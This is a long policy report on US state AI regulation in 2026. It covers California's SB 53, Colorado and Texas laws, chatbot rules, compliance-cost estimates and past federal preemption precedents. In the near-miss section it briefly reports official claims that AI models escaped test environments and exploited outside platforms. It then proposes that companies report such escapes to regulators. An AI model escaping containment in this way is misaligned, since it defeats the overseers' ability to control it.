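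In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign each risk a tier from one to three. By September, it had assigned no tiers to the major models it had released since May, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. It instead assessed them under an older internal framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control. The Midas Project now counts at least three violations in 2026. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies.

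No court has ruled on these allegations. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, could compare what OpenAI promised with what it published, and name the missing assessments, only because both documents were public. SB 53 deserves some credit for that, and the example supports AEI's argument for transparency. But only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and as of early December no penalty under the law was publicly known.

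Incident reports are harder to study because the law exempts them from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals annually from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). For now, outsiders cannot tell how many reports companies have filed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the subject, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

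California's most serious action against a frontier developer relies on much older law. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that its practices were a public nuisance and its safety promises were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes to those practices and make the company give up the profits from them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A win for the state would show that a general law can reach conduct that California's AI-specific law missed, while a loss would strengthen the argument for clearer duties.

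### Colorado and Texas

In 2024, Colorado passed SB 205, which tried to regulate "high-risk" AI systems used to make decisions about education, employment, housing, credit, insurance and health care. The act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, whether intended or not. For example, the maker of a tenant-screening program would have had to check whether it was unfairly rejecting applicants of one race and, if so, try to correct the problem.

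Governor Jared Polis signed the act but expressed doubts about it. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it in a special session. In October 2025 Polis set up a working group of developers, businesses, labor and advocacy groups, and in March 2026 the group proposed a new version, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026). The legislature then replaced the act with the lighter SB 189.

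Colorado's original act never took effect, so the state learned how businesses and the governor reacted to the prospect of a broad duty, but not whether the duty would reduce discrimination or what compliance would cost. The state could have learned more by starting with one kind of decision. Mortgage lending would have been a good choice, because many lenders already have to record applicants' race and whether they got the loan.

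California's experience suggests that Colorado's difficulty was not unusual. In 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required notice and fairness measures from employers that use AI in employment decisions. He considered the bill too broad and its standards unclear. These objections deserve weight because a small employer that buys hiring software may not know how to test it. But they concern the design of particular bills and don't show that discrimination by AI is too rare to need a law.

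Texas chose a narrower approach with its 2025 act, TRAIGA. The act requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It bars those agencies from using AI to manipulate behavior or for social scoring, which means rating people on their general behavior. It also forbids anyone to develop AI systems intended for certain harmful purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. The attorney general can seek $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot, with daily fines if the violation continues. The act also created a sandbox for testing products under relaxed rules.

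The main difference from Colorado is what the state has to prove. A ban on systems built for a harmful purpose does not protect older applicants from a hiring tool that unfairly rejects them without being designed to. But it is much less of a burden on honest companies, because they do not have to look for effects they never intended. That may be one reason the ban passed in a Republican state while the act in Democratic Colorado collapsed.

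TRAIGA shows that Republican states have passed AI regulation despite suspicion of it in Washington. It is not yet clear whether the act has protected anyone. It created a seven-member council that can monitor AI use and publish reports, which would be a good place to record complaints and how agencies handled them.

### Companion chatbots

Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have also regulated companion chatbots, which hold personal and often emotional conversations with users. The deaths of teenagers who had been talking to chatbots made the subject urgent. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Idaho also has a law on conversational AI and child safety.

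The stricter bill failed here as well. Newsom vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, which would have restricted harmful chatbot interactions with minors, because he thought it might in effect stop them from using chatbots. He also said that SB 243 already dealt with the bill's central concerns. But the two bills are based on different ideas of the danger. Telling teenagers that a chatbot is a machine helps if they are confused about that, but it may not make those who already know it any safer from a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

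Florida's legislature considered a bill that would provide parental controls and let parents see their children's chatbot conversations. By April 2026 it had advanced in the state Senate but stalled in the House, whose speaker, Daniel Perez, prefers that the federal government lead on AI. This is a small example of how the mere prospect of federal rules can slow state legislation.

Chatbot laws should be easier to evaluate than frontier-model laws. Researchers do not need a company's permission to pose as a troubled 14-year-old and record the chatbot's answers. They could send the same messages from Idaho and from a state with no such law, before and after a rule took effect. If the answers improved in both states, that would suggest the company had responded to the rule by changing its product everywhere, provided nothing else had prompted the change. Better answers would not prove that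 fewer children came to harm, but they would be a much more direct measure of whether these laws serve their purpose than a count of the companies that display a notice.

### What evidence could arrive by 2028

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Ziosi 2026), explains that SB 53 is meant to address the risk that lawmakers will write bad rules if they act too early or may fail to prevent a disaster if they wait too long. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage risk so that later laws can rest on better evidence. It is therefore fair to judge SB 53 by the information it has produced as well as by whether it has made anyone safer.

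SB 53's record on that test is modest so far. Much of the most important public evidence of 2026 came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own account and the investigators OpenAI chose to admit, and SB 53 required none of it. Ziosi treats the law as a first step and says California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

California's first incident totals, due in 2027, may be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that the models were safe, that the definition of an incident was too narrow or that companies had failed to report. Illinois's audits should be more useful, because outside auditors will check whether large developers keep their promises. If a company uses the same framework in both states, an Illinois auditor could also find violations of California law.

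States need to count near misses to learn whether a rule reduces harm, because catastrophes are too rare to compare. The California governor's office refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If companies had to report every escape, how long it went unnoticed, and how many tests they had run, regulators could see whether fewer escapes or faster detection followed a new containment rule. The number of reported escapes would probably rise in the first year because reporting had become compulsory, so the state would need to start collecting reports well before it imposed the rule.

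## What differing state rules cost, and when one state's rule governs everyone

A company that operates nationwide has to follow every state's AI rules. Critics call these differing rules a patchwork, and use them as their main argument for a single national rule.

### The case against state variation

Adam Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He told a House subcommittee that AI products serve a national market and improve as more people use them, so barriers between states make them worse for everyone (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). States also define basic terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision" differently, so a company must work out separately in each state whether a law covers it. Thierer adds that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified information to judge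 frontier models, and that a confusing system would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

The burden is heaviest for small firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to read the law and set up a system to follow it no matter how little it sells. A $300,000 compliance cost is 15 percent of revenue for a company with $2 million in sales, but 0.015 percent for one with $2 billion. Frazier told Lawfare that the largest AI companies have whole teams for this work and barely notice the expense.

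Critics also object that one large state can make policy for the rest. Voters in Ohio, for example, cannot remove a California legislator whose bill changes the software they use. When President Trump launched his AI plan in July 2025, he said that with 50 sets of laws "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules" (R Street Institute, 2025).

Some Democratic governors share these worries. Thierer quotes Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York. Hochul said in September 2025 that differing state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation", and she signed the RAISE Act three months later. Industry groups were still making the same complaint in December 2026. Jones (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, cites varying definitions,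 duties and enforcement standards.

The two main complaints about state AI rules are that differing rules are costly to follow and that one state should not set the rules for everyone. These cannot both apply in full to the same rule, because one state's rule governs everyone only when companies follow it everywhere, and then they avoid the cost of doing something different in each state.

### Bills and laws

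Most state AI bills fail, though critics often measure the patchwork by the number of bills. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. In 2024, states passed 99 of 634 bills. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, 27 of the 144 laws contained no mandates.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted far fewer bills because it included only measures that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210, of which 20 passed.

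States passed AI laws slightly more slowly in the first half of 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. The laws came from 29 states, down from 39. Some legislatures, including California's, were still in session, so the final total for 2026 will be higher. The 2025 totals of 144 and 159 come from trackers that define an AI law differently, so only figures from the same tracker show a trend.

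Even an accurate count of state AI laws is a poor measure of the burden they place on companies. In 2024, 22 states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). A company can meet the core of all 22 bans by blocking such images everywhere. Colorado's original AI act, by contrast, was a single law that could have required new paperwork from thousands of employers.

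### When costs add up

State rules nest when meeting the strictest one also satisfies the others. Suppose ten states require developers to report serious incidents, some within 15 days and at least one within 72 hours. Staff who can investigate and report within 15 days would cost a company $200,000 a year, and staff who can do so within 72 hours would cost $300,000. Filing a report with each state costs another $1,000. The company hires the faster team and reports an incident to all ten states, for a total of $310,000.

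A uniform national rule with a 72-hour deadline would cost $301,000, so the differences between the states add only $9,000. Most of the extra expense comes from the strict deadline, which Congress could also impose.

With other rules, meeting the strictest state's version does not satisfy the rest. Suppose ten states each require a yearly bias test of hiring software, but each uses its own definition of bias, categories of applicants and form. If every test costs $30,000, a company operating in all ten pays $300,000 a year. A single national test would cost $30,000, so the differences between the states' rules account for the other $270,000.

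| States with a rule | Nested reporting deadlines | One national 72-hour deadline | Separate bias tests | One national bias test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $310,000 | $301,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| 50 | $350,000 | $301,000 | $1,500,000 | $30,000 |

Sometimes one product cannot satisfy two states' rules. One state might require hiring software to adjust applicants' scores until different racial groups pass at the same rate, while another bans any adjustment by race. The company would then have to maintain two versions or stop selling in one of the states.

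Some rules for hiring software already differ enough that complying with one does not satisfy another. New York City requires a comparison of how often a tool selects people from different groups, while Colorado's original act required an impact assessment without saying which measure to use. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that one employer may use a résumé reader audited for New York and a ranking program documented for Colorado. No rule specifies how to combine the two sets of paperwork into an assessment of the whole system.

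Outright conflicts may be rare, however. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for following Canada's federal and provincial AI requirements together, identifies 23 requirements that overlap between jurisdictions, such as telling people when AI is involved in a decision, and very few that are incompatible. Some of the Canadian items are only recommendations, which are easier to reconcile than binding duties, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence for the United States.

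### What the cost estimates measure

The published cost estimates are forecasts, and most come from groups that want Congress to override state laws. Even the App Association, which represents small developers and warns of heavy costs, told S&P Global that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

The largest cost estimate, for privacy laws, comes from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. Its 2022 paper *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* estimated that 50 state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. ITIF counted each state's privacy restrictions from 2003 to 2021 and compared them with industry profits. Each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in profits. California's consumer privacy law added ten restrictions, so ITIF estimated its cost within the state at 3.9 percent of California's $1.19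 trillion in private profits, or about $46 billion a year. It then added $32 billion for businesses in other states.

The out-of-state figure depends heavily on the assumption that each state's law adds a separate cost. The model adds a share of every other state's restrictions to each state's score, based on the size of the other state's consumer economy. As ITIF describes the method, it makes no adjustment for laws that a company can satisfy with the same work. If Virginia and Colorado give people the same right to delete their data, a company can build one deletion system for both, but the model still adds a cost for the second law. State privacy laws overlap a great deal. Crenshaw (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that most of the 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws have followed Virginia's approach, while California and Maryland are stricter.

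In the best-known estimate for AI, the Common Sense Institute (2025) projected that Colorado's original act would reduce employment by roughly 40,000 jobs and economic output by nearly $7 billion in 2030. It assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries and used a standard economic model to trace the effects. The projection can be no more reliable than the 1 percent figure, which the institute chose to illustrate a small burden and did not measure.

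The institute also projected about 30,000 lost jobs in the wider technology sector. This figure draws on a study that found the average European venture-capital deal raised almost 40 percent less after the EU's privacy law took effect. The institute applied a similar percentage to the technology sector's contribution to Colorado's growth. But a drop in deal size does not mean that a whole sector's growth falls by the same percentage.

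Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, extended the Colorado estimate to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs. They say the institute "projects" the 1 percent, although it was a starting assumption. More importantly, their calculation applies Colorado's requirements in every state. It therefore estimates the effect of one strict, uniform rule, and a federal law copied from Colorado's would produce the same number. The James Madison Institute's (2025) estimate that strict AI rules would cost Florida $38 billion a year has a similar problem. It relies on assumed productivity losses and does not separate the effect of Florida's own rules from that of other states' rules.

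California's official estimate for its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits is more transparent. The economists asked people in industry how long the work would take, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). They estimated that a company's first risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average hourly wage of $56.40, or $6,768. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $835 million of the first-year total of about $3.4 billion. After the agency narrowed the rules, it cut its ten-year estimate from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

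Rinehart thinks the official hours are too low. He asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and two estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first risk assessment. He admits that all the estimates, including his own, are "heroic". The chatbots had no records of what companies spent, so their answers are weak evidence that the economists were wrong. The agency's estimate of the benefits deserves at least as much doubt. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reports it as $282 billion over ten years, almost 60 times the cost, mostly from an expected fall in crime.

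Some popular figures for compliance costs do not measure the cost of state AI laws. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) says compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. The App Association (2025) traces a 17.22 percent figure to an EU-funded study, so that figure cannot measure the cost of differences between American states' laws. Fortune also cites a "compliance trap" in which tripling fixed compliance costs turns a startup's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. The arithmetic holds only if compliance already takes 10 percent of revenue. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) uses the same term for the experience of PerceptIn, a self-driving startup that worked in several countries. In China, one of PerceptIn's problems was a lack of relevant rules, so it had to design its own tests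 to get approval.

Crenshaw and Richards say that California's new rules will cost the state's small businesses nearly $16,000 a year each, and they warn that a coffee shop owner might avoid using AI to expand across state lines. But California's privacy law would cover very few coffee shops, because it applies only above certain thresholds. According to ITIF, the original version covered a business only if it had more than $25 million in revenue, traded in the data of more than 50,000 residents, or earned most of its income from selling personal data.

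In the Chamber's survey, 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and a third said they would use AI less if they had to follow rules like Colorado's and California's. The second answer could reflect dislike of strict rules as much as difficulty following rules that vary by state. A better study would ask the same companies how many hours they spent complying with their first, second and tenth state AI laws.

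### Why one state's rule can spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the tendency of a large, strict market to raise standards elsewhere. The name comes from California's car-emission rules. The effect depends on whether a company would lose too much by leaving the strict market, and whether selling one product everywhere is cheaper than making a separate version for the strict market.

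California easily meets the first condition. It produces 14.5 percent of U.S. economic output, according to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?*, and many leading developers have their headquarters there. Whether it meets the second condition depends on the rule.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, including $1.5 billion in California, and the state requires a safer training method. Using that method for the company's one model costs $20 million, while training a second model just for California costs $200 million. The company will use the safer method for its one model, so people in Ohio will get the safer model too.

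Now suppose California requires a warning that annoys users and reduces sales by 0.5 percent. Showing it nationwide would cost $50 million, but showing it only in California would cost $7.5 million plus a small software expense. The company will probably limit the warning to California.

Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, and lets people sue over violations. ITIF reports that Nest, which makes smart-home devices, left facial recognition out of its products in Illinois, and that the facial-recognition company Clearview AI pulled out of the state. So the strictest state's law does not always set the standard for the whole country. It is most likely to do so when it regulates how AI models are trained, because developers sell the same trained model everywhere.

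Disclosure rules spread even more easily. Once a developer publishes its safety framework to comply with California law, anyone in the country can read it.

This also affects what states can learn. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Dan Burk, who argued in 1997 that if online services everywhere follow the strictest state, no state can experiment with lighter rules. Stricter states can still experiment, but if a developer changes its model for every customer, researchers have no unaffected state to use for comparison.

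Researchers could compare the model before and after the change, but developers change many other things between versions. Researchers could also compare large developers with companies just below the law's revenue threshold, but there are so few frontier developers of any size that one unusual company could distort the result.

### The constitutional limit

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this a limit on what states may do even when Congress has not acted, called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly stops a state from favoring its own businesses over those of other states. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Thierer relies on this test when he argues that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional.

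The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very cramped conditions, wherever the farm was. Californians get almost all their pork from other states, and the producers argued that the law would force farmers across the country to change their methods. They did not claim that it favored California farms.

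All nine justices rejected a rule that would automatically invalidate a state law for its practical effects in other states, but they disagreed about the balancing test. Five upheld the dismissal of the producers' claim, some because they thought judges could not weigh money against the welfare of pigs, and others because they thought the producers had not described a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The other four would have let the claim continue. Six justices still accepted that a court may strike down a neutral law with an excessive burden, so the test survives, but it is hard to meet.

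A developer that challenged California's SB 53 would face a similar difficulty. The law treats California and out-of-state companies alike, and a rule on how developers train models for sale in California resembles one on how farmers raise pigs for sale there. Developers could argue that an AI model is harder to separate by state than pork is, but the Court has rejected the argument that large effects elsewhere are enough to invalidate a state law. California's position would be weaker if it tried to punish a company with no connection to the state for training a model in Texas.

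Directly conflicting rules are also more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, which conflicted with an Arkansas rule requiring straight ones. Two states that required incompatible training for the same model would invite a similar challenge, although in the pork decision the Court treated cases about trucks and trains as a separate line.

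Congress could settle these questions in a federal floor because it can authorize state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but the authorization would have to be clear. A savings clause that provides only that the federal statute does not displace state laws might not protect them from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

### Can the industry cope?

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier think the complaint about a patchwork of state rules "rings hollow" (*Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, 2025). They point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have coped with local rules. AI companies are among the most valuable in the world and already comply with EU rules much more demanding than those of American states.

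Their point about the big developers is convincing, but some of their examples are less helpful because Congress has limited how much state rules can differ in several of these industries. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers could cope with two emission standards, California's and everyone else's, but not more. The wealth of the largest AI companies also doesn't help a small employer that uses hiring software in six states.

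There are two better ways to lower compliance costs for small companies. Lawmakers can exempt these companies, as the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do, and AI may make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes that some rules take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. Automation would help with forms and routine documentation, but a company that had to build two versions of a product would still pay for both.

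### Whether any state governs the industry in late 2026

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared chaos of conflicting rules had not appeared and that no state was about to set national policy across the AI industry. They argued that Congress should step in against an outlier state only if that state's rule was seriously flawed and likely to become a national standard in practice.

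Their finding still holds for AI used in everyday decisions. Colorado, their main candidate for an outlier, replaced its act before the act took effect. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad state protection against discrimination by algorithms in 2026.

For frontier models, the finding is only partly true now. New York and Illinois have followed California, and large developers have to publish safety frameworks that anyone in the country can read. In this limited area, California has come close to setting national policy. But the three laws mostly overlap, so a company can use much of the same work to comply with all of them. The main addition is Illinois's yearly audit. From 2028, frontier developers will in effect be audited for the whole country under that one state's law, unless they leave Illinois or Congress intervenes. Bullock objects that the audits will be too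 lenient, which is not the danger that critics of outlier states have in mind.

California's November proposals could change this. State safety standards and a power to shut down models would apply to the product itself, so the companies could not easily confine the effects to California. If the legislature passes the proposals, President Trump's warning about the strictest state will be much more accurate.

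Chatbot rules are the most likely source of a costly patchwork. By July 2026, states had introduced more than 100 companion chatbot bills that year and enacted 14. Most of the new laws build on California's and New York's, requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures on self-harm and sexual content. But Babwah Brennen found a partisan split over age checks and parental supervision, and Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the requirements as "increasingly fragmented". For example, one state might require that parents have access to a teenager's conversations while another protects the teenager's privacy.

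Congress could reduce these costs without stopping states from setting stricter rules. Thierer suggests that NIST, the federal standards agency, help states agree on common definitions for child-safety laws. The same approach would work for the bias tests in the earlier example. If ten states accepted one $30,000 test and each charged $1,000 to process the results, the company's bill would fall from $300,000 to $40,000, and each state could still decide what results were good enough.

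## What happened when Congress faced the same choice before

The question of whether states should be free to go further than a federal rule came up for wages, medical records, car exhaust, spam and mortgages before it came up for AI. Congress and federal agencies have answered it in different ways, and researchers have measured the results in some of these fields.

Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed how Congress divided power with the states over earlier technologies, from aircraft to genetically modified food. Congress usually overrode state law to stop conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain one outlier state, or to use federal expertise. It normally replaced the state laws with a federal rule, and it rarely took over a whole policy area. The major laws tended to have support from both parties and to pass after state rules had started to conflict but before they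 became entrenched. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that Congress has not always chosen well.

### Floors under wages and medical privacy

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage and let states set higher ones. This floor is simple because anyone can see which of two wages is higher. Congress last voted for an increase in 2007, and the rate reached $7.25 an hour in 2009. By 2025, prices had risen by about half, but the federal rate had not changed. By then 30 states and the District of Columbia had higher minimums. The law let most states make up for Congress's inaction, but that did not help low-paid workers in the other 20.

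Differences between states also let economists study the effects of minimum wages. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 while neighboring Pennsylvania stayed at the federal level. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change and found no sign that it had reduced employment. Other economists used payroll records to dispute this finding, and the argument went on for decades. The comparison was possible because a wage law applies where a person works, so New Jersey's increase did not apply to jobs in Pennsylvania.

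Medical privacy is a closer parallel to AI because the rules differ in kind. In the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), Congress gave itself three years to pass a medical-privacy law and directed the Department of Health and Human Services to write rules if Congress did not. Congress missed the deadline, and most hospitals and insurers had to follow the department's rules from April 2003.

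HIPAA can preempt a state law only if the law is "contrary" to the federal rule, a test that closely follows ordinary conflict preemption. Even a contrary law survives if it is "more stringent", which the regulations define separately for different kinds of rule. For disclosure, the more stringent law is generally the one that forbids more sharing, while for patients' access to their own records it is the one that gives more access. An AI statute could similarly treat more frequent audits and more independent auditors as separate measures of strictness, so that a court would not have to weigh one against the other.

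Because HIPAA sets only a floor, hospitals that exchange records across state lines have to deal with different consent rules. The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found in 2009 that state laws restricting disclosure had reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by about a quarter, apparently because the records were less useful when hospitals could not easily share them. But California's medical-privacy law gives patients a right to sue over a leaked record, which HIPAA does not. A federal ceiling would have made sharing easier but removed that right.

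### California's car-emission waiver

The Clean Air Act of 1970 treats state standards for outdoor air and new cars differently. Its outdoor air standards are a floor, and California and Connecticut have set stricter standards, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*. For new cars, the Act bars states from setting their own emission standards, with an exception for California.

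The exception is older than the Act. As Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers at first argued that only California needed such rules. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own, the carmakers asked for national standards instead. Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but let California apply for waivers.

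The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant California a waiver unless the state fails to meet one of three requirements. California must reasonably judge that its standards are at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", so it can be laxer on one pollutant if the whole package is as strict. It must need the standards because of "compelling and extraordinary conditions", and it must give carmakers enough time to comply. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give two years' notice. Carmakers therefore never have to meet more than two sets of standards, however many states want stricter rules.

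For decades this arrangement let one state try rules that the country could later adopt. California set greenhouse-gas limits for cars in 2004, and the first federal limits followed in 2010. But the waiver depends on who is president. The EPA refused a waiver for the 2004 limits in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew a later one in 2019 and restored it in 2022. California applied in May 2023 for a waiver for its rule phasing out sales of new gasoline cars, and the EPA took until December 2024 to grant it.

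Congress then cancelled that waiver and two others for trucks. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber overturn a recent agency rule. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that the Act did not apply because a waiver was not a rule. The Senate still went ahead, voting 51 to 44 in May 2025, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12.

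California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the Act. The dispute affects more than the three waivers, because after a cancellation the Act forbids an agency to issue a rule that is "substantially the same" without new legislation. But the Act limits judicial review, and a resolution that both chambers pass and the president signs is itself a law, so what the Senate called it may not matter in court.

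A private agreement gave California little protection. In 2023 the major truck makers promised to meet its standards even if the state lost the legal power to impose them. Four of them sued in August 2025 to get out of the deal, and that October a federal judge temporarily barred California from enforcing it. A state that tries to replace a preempted AI law with promises from developers should expect similar trouble.

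### Breach notification: fifty states and no general federal rule

California's 2003 law on data breaches requires organizations to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal information. Every other state had passed a similar law by 2018, and Congress has passed only narrower laws for fields such as health care. Each state's law protects its own residents, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data has to follow California's law.

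The first careful test of state data breach disclosure laws, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), found that they reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. It used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. They adjusted for permanent differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

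In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the reduction at 5.7 percent, worth about $87 million a year, with a margin of error from $25 million to $150 million. They found no extra benefit from stricter laws, and they suspected that people soon began to ignore breach notices. In one survey they cite, 44 percent of identity-theft victims had ignored one.

Later studies differ on whether the benefit lasted. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) found an early fall in identity theft but no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. They also found no fall in the number of breaches, but that result is hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues had warned, a law that forces companies to report breaches makes breaches look more common.

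*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) looked at individual provisions instead of treating all the laws as the same. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity-theft rates had followed a similar path before adoption.

| Provision | Estimated effect on identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must notify a state regulator | About 10% lower |
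| Law also covers breaches of encrypted data | About 10% lower |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected, or a right to sue | About 3–5% lower |
| Company must send notices even when it judges the risk of harm low | About 5% higher |

These results are especially useful for designing AI incident reporting. They suggest that reporting to a regulator does more good than notifying the public, and that requiring reports of trivial events can backfire. Researchers could not have learned this if Congress had imposed one uniform rule in 2004.

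The two later studies recommend different federal laws. Vaaler and Greenwood want a national regime with common technical standards and an expert body that publishes the data. Kesari wants a federal floor, and warns that a law copying only what every state already requires would probably achieve nothing and might block further improvements. The proposals are partly compatible, because a federal body could collect comparable data while states kept the power to add duties.

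Leaving everything to the states was also slow. Alabama and South Dakota passed their laws 15 years after California did, and a federal minimum could have covered their residents much sooner. Evidence took time too. The published estimate came in 2011, eight years after California's law, and Kesari worked out which provisions helped about twenty years after it.

### Spam

In 2003, California passed a law against sending commercial email to people who had not agreed to it, and let recipients sue for up to $1,000 a message. Before the law could take effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies send such email until the recipient asks them to stop. The Act displaced state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, apart from bans on falsehood and deception. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce it, but ordinary recipients cannot sue.

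The case for a single rule was reasonable, because an email address does not show which state its owner lives in, and a company that wanted to obey California's law might have had to apply it to everyone. Legitimate marketers got a clear standard and mostly followed it. Spam as a whole kept growing for several years, though much of it came from senders who would have ignored California's law too. Filters probably did more than the federal law to keep spam out of inboxes. No one knows whether consent and private lawsuits would have worked better, because the federal ceiling took effect before any state could try them.

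### National banks and predatory lending

The best evidence on a federal ceiling comes from mortgages. A 1994 federal statute covered only loans so expensive that almost no lenders made them. In 1999 North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending, and by 2007 about half the states had laws that went beyond federal requirements. These laws restricted features such as penalties for paying off a loan early, or required lenders to check that borrowers could afford the payments.

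In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted them and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws. Federal supervision continued, but mainly through non-binding guidelines, examinations and orders to individual banks. Independent mortgage companies still had to follow state law, so researchers could compare them with the exempt lenders in the same states.

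*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) studied about 1.1 million riskier mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and then sold to investors. It counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

Ding and colleagues found their clearest result in fixed-rate refinancing. Before the OCC's rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in states without them. Afterward they were only 14 percent lower, so the relative odds had risen by about 32 percent. Some of this increase reflected worsening local markets, because the relative odds for independent companies' loans had also risen, by roughly 10 percent. Removing that part leaves a 20 percent increase, which Ding and colleagues attribute to preemption.

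The effect was much smaller for other loans. For adjustable-rate refinancing it was about 1 percent in 2004 and zero after that, and for home purchases the national banks did no worse than the market. Ding and colleagues suggest that state laws were weaker on home purchases, so preemption removed less. The study therefore does not show that preemption raised defaults for every type of loan, and its sample left out loans that ended in repayment or foreclosure before December 2006.

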